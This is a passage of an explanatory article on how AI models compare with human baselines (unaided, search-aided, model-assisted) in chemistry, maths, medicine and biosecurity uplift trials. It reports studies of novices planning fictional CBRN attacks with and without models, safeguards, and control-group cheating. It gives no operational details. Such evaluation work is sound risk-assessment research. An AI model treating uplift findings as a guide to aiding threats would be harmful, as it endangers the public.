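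On a sample of questions from a German certification exam on restricted chemicals, the chemists scored 3% and GPT-4 scored 71%. The exam covers published regulations, which chemists with web access and enough time should have been able to look up. The result suggests that they had little outside help on these questions.

Models did worse on questions that required facts from specialised databases. Adding a program that searches research papers didn't help, because the papers didn't contain those facts. A chemist with the right website open should have a clear advantage over a closed-book model on these questions.

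Models also did poorly at predicting how many signals a molecule would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard way of studying its structure. On this task o1-preview got only 22% right. The chemists had an advantage because they saw a drawing of each molecule, which makes symmetry much easier to judge than the line of text the models received.

Körner also reports that the chemists sometimes said they could not answer a question with certainty, whereas the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. The accuracy scores do not show this difference, but someone choosing whom to consult would want to know about it too.

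### Time

Short time limits probably lowered the FrontierMath teams' scores considerably. The teams had less than 12 minutes per problem, or roughly 50 to 60 minutes of one person's time if the members split up the work. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The teams might well have beaten o4-mini if they had been given a week.

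SecureBio's account of the virology test does not state a time limit. A short limit would have lowered the experts' scores, but probably by less than on the medical certification exams. The virology questions were selected because web searches fail to answer them, so extra search time should help less.

### Pay and effort

FrontierMath's organisers paid $1,000, $800 and $400 in prizes for the top three places and $150 to each of the other participants, or about $33 an hour. These are reasonable incentives, but the prizes depended on points, while the published comparison with the model uses the percentage of problems solved. An advanced problem earned two points and a general one earned one, and a team got an extra point for each subject in which it solved a problem. A team trying to win might therefore have skipped an easy general problem to work on a hard advanced one, which would lower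 its percentage.

ChemBench relied on volunteers. According to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the project's leader, the team invited colleagues and built a website with a leaderboard. The leaderboard may have motivated some of them to try hard, but 236 questions is a lot to ask of volunteers, and tired or hurried people make mistakes. Such mistakes would have made the models' lead look larger than it was.

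The virology test uses all-or-nothing scoring, so one careless mistake on a statement loses the whole question. Poor effort by many participants could therefore explain a fair part of the low average. It is a less convincing explanation for why GPT-5.5 beat every expert, because even the most careful expert scored lower than the model.

### Numbers of people

Having few participants mainly makes a result uncertain rather than biasing it. With 23 problems, the standard error of the model's 22% score is about 9 percentage points, several times its lead over the average team. ChemBench's nineteen chemists are enough to show that a typical participant was well behind o1-preview, but not to estimate how an outstanding specialist would do.

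Testing only a small group of experts makes it easier to conclude that a model beats *every* expert, because the best of a hundred virologists will usually outscore the best of twenty. Short question sets make that conclusion harder to reach, because an expert can get a very high score by luck. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in his or her field.

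### Specialty

Matching questions to specialists raises the human score. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical explanations, eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% in his own domain. At least five chemists chose the official answer on 94.0% of the questions. Of 140 errors by GPT-5.4, 125 were on questions that at least five chemists had answered correctly. The verdict on a model could therefore depend on whether the baseline is the average chemist, the specialist or the majority.

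The virology test matched questions to people most closely, which favours the experts. It relied on their own descriptions of their expertise, so anyone who claimed too wide a specialty would have received some unsuitable questions. FrontierMath's organisers matched the problems to the participants as a group, but no single team covered every field, so the average team's score underestimates what specialists can do. ChemBench's questions ranged across chemistry. At least thirteen of its nineteen participants were doctoral students, and the wide coverage probably lowered their scores most in subjects outside their own research.

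Experts can also be matched too closely to the questions they answer. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions in Europe, six leading models without tools did worse than human experts, whose answers achieved a solve rate of 92.4% in blind grading by independent specialists. But those experts had also written the questions, and they answered only 33 of the 413. Someone who wrote a question knows which considerations it is meant to raise, so this baseline probably overstates how well another expert in the same field would do.

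## Doctors tested unaided, with references and against a model

Medicine is the field where researchers have tried nearly every baseline. They have tested doctors from memory, with search engines and reference works, and with a language model, sometimes on the same cases. Readers can estimate from the results how much of a model's lead over doctors disappears when the doctors can look things up.

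### Six cases in an hour

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to two groups. Both could use their usual resources, such as Google or UpToDate (the clinical reference from the recertification trial). One group also had GPT-4. About half the physicians were fully trained, and the rest were residents, still training in a specialty.

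Each participant had an hour for up to six *vignettes*, written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. These described real patients and came from an unpublished collection, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the answers and the doctors couldn't find them online. The researchers also replaced some telltale terms with plain descriptions. "Livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash, so a doctor who wanted to search for the medical term had to supply it herself.

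Graders scored each participant's three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis on the list earned one point, the best final diagnosis earned two, and each next step earned up to two. Next steps could therefore earn six points in total, compared with two for the final diagnosis. The graders didn't know which group an answer came from.

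Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated lead over the doctors with conventional resources was 16 points (2 to 30).

The doctors gained little from a tool that outscored them, though all 22 whose chat records survived had used it. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting partly explains the small gain, because the researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote their own. The doctors also had to read GPT-4's answers and write up their own reasoning, and they typically spent about nine minutes on each case. Both groups might have scored higher with more time, since doctors taking certification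 exams needed extra time to benefit from references.

The trial had no group working from memory, so it can't show what the references themselves were worth.

### Decisions about what to do next

A companion trial tested *management*, which means deciding what to do about a patient's condition. There is often no single right answer. A doctor who happens to find a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to return, or just repeat the scans if the patient has a short life expectancy.

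Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians an hour to work through five such cases. All of them could again use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. A panel of five doctors wrote the scoring rubric for each case and gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Few people would think of every reasonable answer, so the percentages are low and 40% isn't a failing mark.

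This time doctors scored higher with GPT-4, averaging 43.0% against 35.7% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it, but its lead over the doctors without it was not statistically significant.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The rubrics didn't penalise wrong suggestions, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors with GPT-4 could have scored better just by writing more. These doctors also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, which may have led them to consider more of the patient's circumstances.

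Wei Xing suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that doctors with GPT-4 may have unconsciously deferred to it, since they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. That fits the management scores but not the diagnostic ones, where doctors with GPT-4 scored well below the model and would have done better by deferring to it more often.

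### How far search closes the gap

The Google study *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the same doctors before and after they searched, using 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty internists, with a median of nine years' experience, read the cases and wrote a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. The main measure was whether the right condition appeared in the first ten.

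Two doctors read each case, and both first answered from memory. One then tried again with internet search and other references. The other tried again with AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis. This second doctor could also use search but rarely did. The starting numbers in the table are calculated from the final scores and the numbers of cases gained and lost.

| | Doctor given search | Doctor given AMIE |
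|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 109 (36.1%) | 94 (31.1%) |
| Wrong at first, right with help | 37 | 73 |
| Right at first, wrong with help | 12 | 11 |
| Right with help | 134 (44.4%) | 156 (51.7%) |

AMIE alone got 59.1%, so search cut the doctors' deficit by a little over a third, from 23.0 points to 14.7.

McDuff and colleagues' overall score of 33.6% for unaided doctors averages the two starting scores. The doctors who went on to search happened to start higher than this average, so subtracting it from their final score of 44.4% would put the gain from search at 10.8 points instead of 8.3. For the same reason, the 7-point difference between the two final scores probably understates how much more AMIE helped than search did.

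Doctors who used search corrected 19% of their wrong lists and made 11% of their right ones wrong, compared with 35% and 12% for doctors who used AMIE. No group made a second attempt without help, so some of these corrections may have come from thinking about the case again.

The result is different if only the first diagnosis on the list counts. Doctors put the right condition first in 15.9% of cases unaided, 24.3% with search and 25.2% with AMIE, while AMIE alone did so in 29.2%. Search closed well over half of the gap between unaided doctors and AMIE alone, and it helped doctors almost as much as AMIE did. McDuff and colleagues think AMIE's main benefit was making the lists more complete.

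The doctors' most popular search tools were UpToDate, Google and PubMed. In interviews, they said searching became difficult when they didn't know how to start or narrow a query, which helps explain why search didn't improve their results more. On internal medicine cases, their own field, they reached 48% with search and 53% with AMIE. On the 42 neurology cases, they reached 37% with search and 51% with AMIE. The neurology sample is small, but the wider gap there is consistent with searchers needing to know a field's vocabulary.

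The doctors had the advantage of seeing images and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE received only text. But the doctors were generalists and earned nothing extra for being right, which favoured AMIE. AMIE always listed ten conditions and the doctors typically listed six or seven, but shortening AMIE's lists to match barely changed its score.

The journal had already published the cases, so the doctors or the model might have come across the answers. A doctor who found the published case should have got it right, so the doctors' score of 44% suggests that few did. McDuff and colleagues identified 56 cases that didn't overlap with the model's training text. On these, AMIE scored 55.4% and doctors with search scored 46.2%, a somewhat smaller lead than on the full set.

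### Doctors without references

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 cases from the same journal into interactive exercises. They did not allow the doctors to search. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on one diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what the participant requests.

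Twenty-one British and American generalist doctors correctly diagnosed an average of 19.9% of their cases. In Microsoft's system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors who debate each step. Using OpenAI's o3, the system scored 80% in a version that limited spending on tests and 85.5% in its most accurate version. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the system's scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't inflate the system's lead, because the models tended to do better on the newest cases.

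The obvious criticism is that doctors don't normally work unaided. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that in practice doctors can use search engines, textbooks and the guidelines built into medical records, consult colleagues, and refer difficult patients to specialists. They discuss the result under the heading of "superhuman performance", but also ask whether the model should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team.

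Nori and colleagues banned searches partly because a search could lead straight to the published case and its answer. They were also concerned that the summaries search engines now show, which are written by language models, might give hints. They said they wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability.

McDuff and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much the ban lowered the doctors' scores. If search had corrected 19% of their wrong answers and spoiled 11% of their right ones, their average score would have risen from about 20% to 33%. The two studies scored answers differently, and doctors who must also choose the tests might gain more or less from searching. But search would have had to help several times as much to bring the average near 80%. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41% without search.

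Access to specialists might have made a bigger difference, but neither study measured it. Testers could allow search without leaking the answers by using unpublished cases, as Goh and colleagues did for their diagnostic trial.

### Drug facts and urgent symptoms

Questions about drugs are a better fit for search, because a reference book usually states the answer. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, wrote multiple-choice questions from the American and British national formularies, which are reference works on medicines. They tested primary care doctors and a later version of AMIE, and both did significantly better with access to drug information. AMIE outperformed the doctors on the questions that pharmacists had rated harder.

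The model's improvement is also relevant to whether training is equivalent to having references available. Medicines are well documented, but AMIE still answered better when given the text, as the much smaller nanochat models did.

When members of the public fall ill, they face the simpler question of how urgently they need help. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) tested three models on 48 vignettes and compared their answers with human answers from an earlier study. The task was to decide whether each patient should see a doctor within a day or could wait.

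| | Right about urgency | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lay people with internet access | 74.1% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 71% | 42% |
| 21 primary care doctors | 91.3% | 83% |
| Three models from 2024 | 92.4% | 85% |

Because there were only two options, the corrected scores show more clearly how far the lay people were behind the doctors, even with the internet. GPT-3 scored about the same as the lay people, and the 2024 models had reached the doctors' level. The models' three suggestions included the right condition in 98.6% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the doctors.

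Forty-eight vignettes are too few to distinguish the newer models' performance from the doctors'. The vignettes were also public by then, so they may have been in the models' training data. Sorich and colleagues don't specify which references the doctors could use. The models' lead over lay people with search is much larger, but it doesn't show how well a lay person would do with a chatbot's help.

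### Stronger models on the same cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, the cases from both of Goh and colleagues' trials and compared its results with the scores from the original trials. The table gives median scores, which for management are slightly lower than the averages above.

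| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

On diagnosis, o1-preview scored an estimated 20 points higher than doctors using conventional resources, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to 41. This lead is larger than GPT-4's 16 points but statistically less certain, because the researchers had only one o1-preview answer for each of the six cases.

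The management gap is far too large to be due to chance, but allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that it can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. One reason for caution is that the rubrics reward long answers, which a doctor with five cases to finish in an hour has less time to write. A blind comparison of answers of equal length would help show how much of the 55 points is due to better decisions.

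The same study included 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internists each listed up to five diagnoses from each patient's records at three stages. When patients first arrived, o1 identified the right condition or something very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. At admission to a ward, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from a model.

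According to an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the two internists used only the information supplied about each patient, so their baseline appears to be unaided, unlike the one from the two trials. The researchers could have let the doctors search without any risk of their finding the answers, because these patients' records aren't online. The published version dropped "superhuman" from its title and abstract.

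Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Gustavo Carneiro, commenting for the Science Media Centre, pointed out that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

### Experts with time to prepare

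Most of these baselines come from generalists working under time pressure. The journal's own cases provide a more demanding baseline, because in each case an expert argues for a diagnosis in front of colleagues and draws on the medical literature. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a search agent called Dr. CaBot to do the same. It searches a collection of 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times before writing its discussion.

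Five internists read pairs of discussions, one by the original expert and one by CaBot, without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the source in 16 of 62 attempts. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and ability to engage a learner. The internists were rating written arguments, and a fluent writer can earn high marks for a wrong diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues describe CaBot as no more accurate than the experts on the final diagnosis, and no less, so its higher ratings may come mostly from how it presented the case.

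OpenAI released the test HealthBench Professional in April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026), which also uses the test, describes it as 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model, each with a separate scoring rubric written by doctors. OpenAI also had doctors write their own replies, with internet access and no time limit. Becker's reports the scores in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

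| | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4, standard version | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

This baseline addresses two objections to the earlier trials. The doctors weren't rushed, and the scoring adjusts for length, so a model can't win just by writing more. The selection of cases probably favoured the doctors too. About a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

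The size of the lead depends on the product. The version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians beat the doctors by 15 points, the standard version beat them by 4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only matched them. OpenAI designed the test, and its own product came first. Scoring by rubric also means that a doctor loses points for leaving out something the rubric's author wanted, even if her shorter reply would have served the patient just as well.

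## Trials that give beginners search alone or search plus a model

Goh and colleagues let all their doctors use ordinary references and also gave half of them GPT-4. Researchers who study the risks of AI run the same kind of trial with beginners. One group gets a search engine, another also gets a language model, and the difference between their scores is called the *uplift*.

Suppose beginners score 10% on a test from memory, 30% with a search engine, and 40% with a search engine and a model. The model's uplift over search is 10 points. If the control group had no internet, the gain attributed to the model would be 30 points, including 20 that the beginners could have gained with search alone.

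### Why risk assessors compare models with search

Risk assessors want to know what a model makes possible beyond what people could already do, because a chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from an encyclopaedia gives a malicious reader nothing new. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists sensitive biological information. The exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have given them the same information.

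Later studies used the internet as the baseline. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and defines the baseline as existing resources (the internet). The research organisation RAND randomly assigned small teams to plan with either the internet alone or the internet plus a model from summer 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

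Company policies now include similar comparisons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, enough help to create a known threat. The help must be meaningful "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at this level.

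Other definitions don't fix a date. Gupta and colleagues, mainly at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, compare a model with other publicly available research and tools, such as standard search, open literature and community forums. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as an internet search. That paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.

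Unless these definitions give a date, their meaning changes as chatbots become ordinary public tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes many capability thresholds for not specifying whether the human baseline includes AI assistance. OpenAI's wording largely avoids this problem because its date is earlier than ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That wording may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

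A company can also act before a trial produces a clear result. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the product as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The Amazon trial shows why the search group is necessary. It recruited 527 people with little or no training in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects to write plans for fictional attacks. One group had only a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third made a plan with search, then used the model to revise it on the second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

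The experts judged between 19% (biology) and 69% (chemistry) of the model's instruction to be at expert level across the four subjects. Only the radiological plans met the study's standard for material uplift over search. The gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who began with the model and for those who revised with it. The other three subjects could therefore have had smaller gains. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

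### Beginners answering biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. In their study, by Scale AI and SecureBio, 57 beginners worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. The control group could search the web, while the others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

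Accuracy rose from about 5% with search alone to over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio. The 4.16 also fits the odds better, since going from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 4 and the accuracy by about 3.5.

Ten people without scientific backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions over two months, so the results on biological knowledge come from very few people. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one of the longer coding tasks. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would.

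The choice of questions probably increased the uplift. SecureBio's virology questions are hard to answer by searching, so beginners with only a search engine were likely to do badly. They scored 5.1%, compared with 27.7% for beginners with models. On questions that a search engine answers easily, the search-only group would score higher and a model would add less.

One task gives some support to this explanation. All participants received the research paper most relevant to the task, and those without models scored slightly higher (58.2%) than those with models (53.4%). The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and some models refused to help. But we would expect this result if much of a model's usefulness on the other tasks came from supplying information that searchers couldn't find.

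The study also compared the beginners with experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The expert scores are therefore search-aided baselines. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The table shows two of those three and the one the experts won. The figure for o3 comes from SecureBio's original virology results.

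| Test | Beginners with search and models | Experts with search | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |

Beginners with search alone scored 10.4% on the pathogen test, a third of the experts' score, and less than a quarter of the experts' score on the virology test. Both groups could search the same web. A model that outperforms "people with search" on these tests might have beaten only the beginners.

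Models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them. About 83% of the beginners with models tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is usually sensible, but someone who can't judge biology may reject a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

*Humanity's Last Exam* was an exception. Beginners with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on this kind of question. However, a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Leaked answers may have raised the beginners' score.

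Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with models were correct about 45% of the time and those with search alone about 35%.

### Beginners working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help with physical work. The trial, held at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models. The participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models but no technical instruction.

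The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

The interval rules out an effect as large as the one on written questions. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, 17 people with model access (about 23%) would have finished, instead of the 4 who did.

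The trial was too small to show whether the model gave a more modest benefit. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

In the secondary results, people with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest effect was on cell culture, which 68.8% of the model group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Those with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

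After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these, more people in the language model group than in the internet group completed the step.

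Small gains at each step can be hard to see in the final result. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model raises the chance of completing each one from 87% to 90%. The chance of finishing the job then doubles from about 6% to 12%, but in groups of 75 people, that means about nine people finish instead of five.

Risk assessors may also care more about rare successes than about the average result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the group with AI as a starting point for detecting successes that happen about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is 63%.

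### Why the written and laboratory results differ

One likely reason is that the expert who wrote each question had already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, so a beginner could give the question straight to a model. The laboratory participants received only broad objectives and had to work out what to ask. The outsider with the broken bolt had the same trouble with a search engine. Differences between the models are unlikely to be the main reason, since both studies used leading models from mid-2025.

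Beginners also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. On one laboratory task, the models often gave incorrect information. The people using them first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Physical skill is another obstacle. A correct description of a technique doesn't give someone practice at it, and a video can show things that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. During the study, people with models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

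People with search alone also did better in the laboratory. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected, whereas searchers answered very few of the virology questions correctly. This gap in what people could do without a model partly explains the difference between the studies' results.

Hong and colleagues also consider whether participants used the models badly. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, for example. But neither heavier use nor more uploads predicted success at cell culture, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have been enough. Better training might still have helped, and so might newer models, which score much higher on the written tests.

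### Members of the public judging medical scenarios

A University of Oxford trial suggests that physical work isn't the only obstacle. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they chose.

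Without users, the three models on average identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The task involved only reading and writing, so the models' knowledge must have failed to reach people through the conversation. People left out details the models needed, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion from a model's reply. In the physician trials, doctors with GPT-4 also scored below GPT-4 alone on diagnosis, though they were much better placed to describe a case and judge the answer.

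Ordinary sources may also have been more useful for the scenarios than for SecureBio's questions, since health services publish plain advice on many common complaints. The models in the Oxford trial are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But a high score for a newer model working alone wouldn't show that it does, because GPT-4o and the others already scored high on identifying conditions on their own.

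### Keeping models out of the control group

Participants assigned to search alone can still open a chatbot or read the AI answers on a search page, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. One of the 16 researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expected cheating to be a particular problem when the control group has only the internet.

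Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which shows search results without the AI Overview. Their platform recorded every use of the models it provided but couldn't detect someone using a chatbot elsewhere. Most people taking the written tests worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for a high score, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a difficult search.

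Hong and colleagues used stricter controls. They supplied the laptops participants searched on and blocked language models, including the AI answers in search engines, on both the device and the network. They also blocked email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the rules prohibited studying the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

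A simple calculation shows how much such cheating could matter. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the group that is allowed to, then

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

With 4 cheaters out of 76, the measured uplift would be about 5% too small, far too little to hide a large effect. But this calculation relies on self-reports, and some participants may not have admitted to cheating. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants can confess without losing their pay, and rewarding people for following the rules.

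Neither a plain results tab nor a firewall removes articles that a language model wrote. McCaslin and colleagues warn that these articles also contaminate the control group, and suggest restricting which search engines and websites the group can use. But those restrictions might also remove good pages, which would make the control group's score too low and the uplift too high.

The Oxford trial avoided this difficulty by letting the control group choose its sources. This works well for testing whether offering people a particular chatbot improves on what they would do anyway, but less well for measuring what they can achieve without AI, because their usual source may be a search page with an AI answer at the top.

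### Whether "a person with search" still means the same thing

In 2021, researchers could create a search-aided baseline by giving someone an ordinary browser. Now they also have to block the AI-generated answers it displays, or the baseline would include help from a language model. The resulting score is still useful for comparing people with models, but it no longer measures what an ordinary person with a browser can do.

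It also does not exactly reproduce the tools of 2021. Today's control participants can find newer papers and tutorials, along with AI-written pages. They may also lose the direct answers that Google was already displaying when Smart and Clowes tested those answers in 2021, because a plain list of links can leave them out. Participants have changed too, since someone who has used chatbots for several years may have learned facts or ways of framing a problem that a firewall cannot remove.

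There is still a good argument for keeping the old baseline. Suppose each of five generations of AI tools lets beginners succeed 20% more often than the generation before it. Trials that compare each new tool with its predecessor will find the same modest gain every time, even though the success rate has risen to about two and a half times its original level. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed calls this a "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI guards against it by fixing its baseline at 2021.

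The argument for updating the baseline concerns decisions about a single new model. If people can already get the same help from a free model, withholding another may prevent little harm. Almost every strong model might show a large uplift over the tools of 2021, so that comparison wouldn't help a company decide whether its newest model adds to the danger.

People making these arguments can confuse the *control condition*, which is what the comparison group uses within a trial, with the *baseline*, which is the reference point for comparing results across trials or over time. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the two, and the researchers they interviewed recommend stating both and, where possible, agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings.

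A trial with three groups could address both arguments. One group would use search with AI blocked, another would use whatever AI tools the public already has, and the third would use those tools plus the new model. The difference between the first and third groups would estimate the total effect of AI, and the difference between the second and third would estimate what the new model adds. The trial would need about 50% more people than one with two groups of the same size, and considerably more if the new model adds little.

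## People and models that both search

When a person and a model can both search, the comparison mostly measures how well each finds, reads and judges sources, although what they already know still helps. Neither side has won consistently. Models have matched or beaten people at finding facts in scientific papers and answering legal research questions, while people have done much better at finding rules and deadlines on government websites. All of these comparisons used models older than the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and several used models from 2024 or earlier.

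*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early comparison of a model and people using the same browser. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3, was trained to search Bing, follow links and quote passages by typing simple commands, while people used a graphical interface. Both wrote paragraph-length answers, with references, to questions from a Reddit forum. Judges preferred the model's answer 56% of the time, with ties counting as half.

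The model, though, wrote 64 answers to each question, and a program trained to predict people's preferences chose one, while the person wrote only one. Judges preferred these selected answers to the model's unselected ones 68% of the time, so a single unselected answer would probably have lost to the person's. Nakano and colleagues also report that judges preferred the model's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. They give this result less weight, partly because many of the questions had only low-effort answers, few of which cited sources.

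### Looking for one fact in the scientific literature

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared biologists with PaperQA2, a search agent that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The agent writes a keyword search, splits the papers it finds into passages and ranks those passages by relevance. A language model then summarises the top-ranked passages and rates how useful each one is. Before it answers, the agent can search again or follow citations to and from the most useful papers. It drew on about 14 papers per question.

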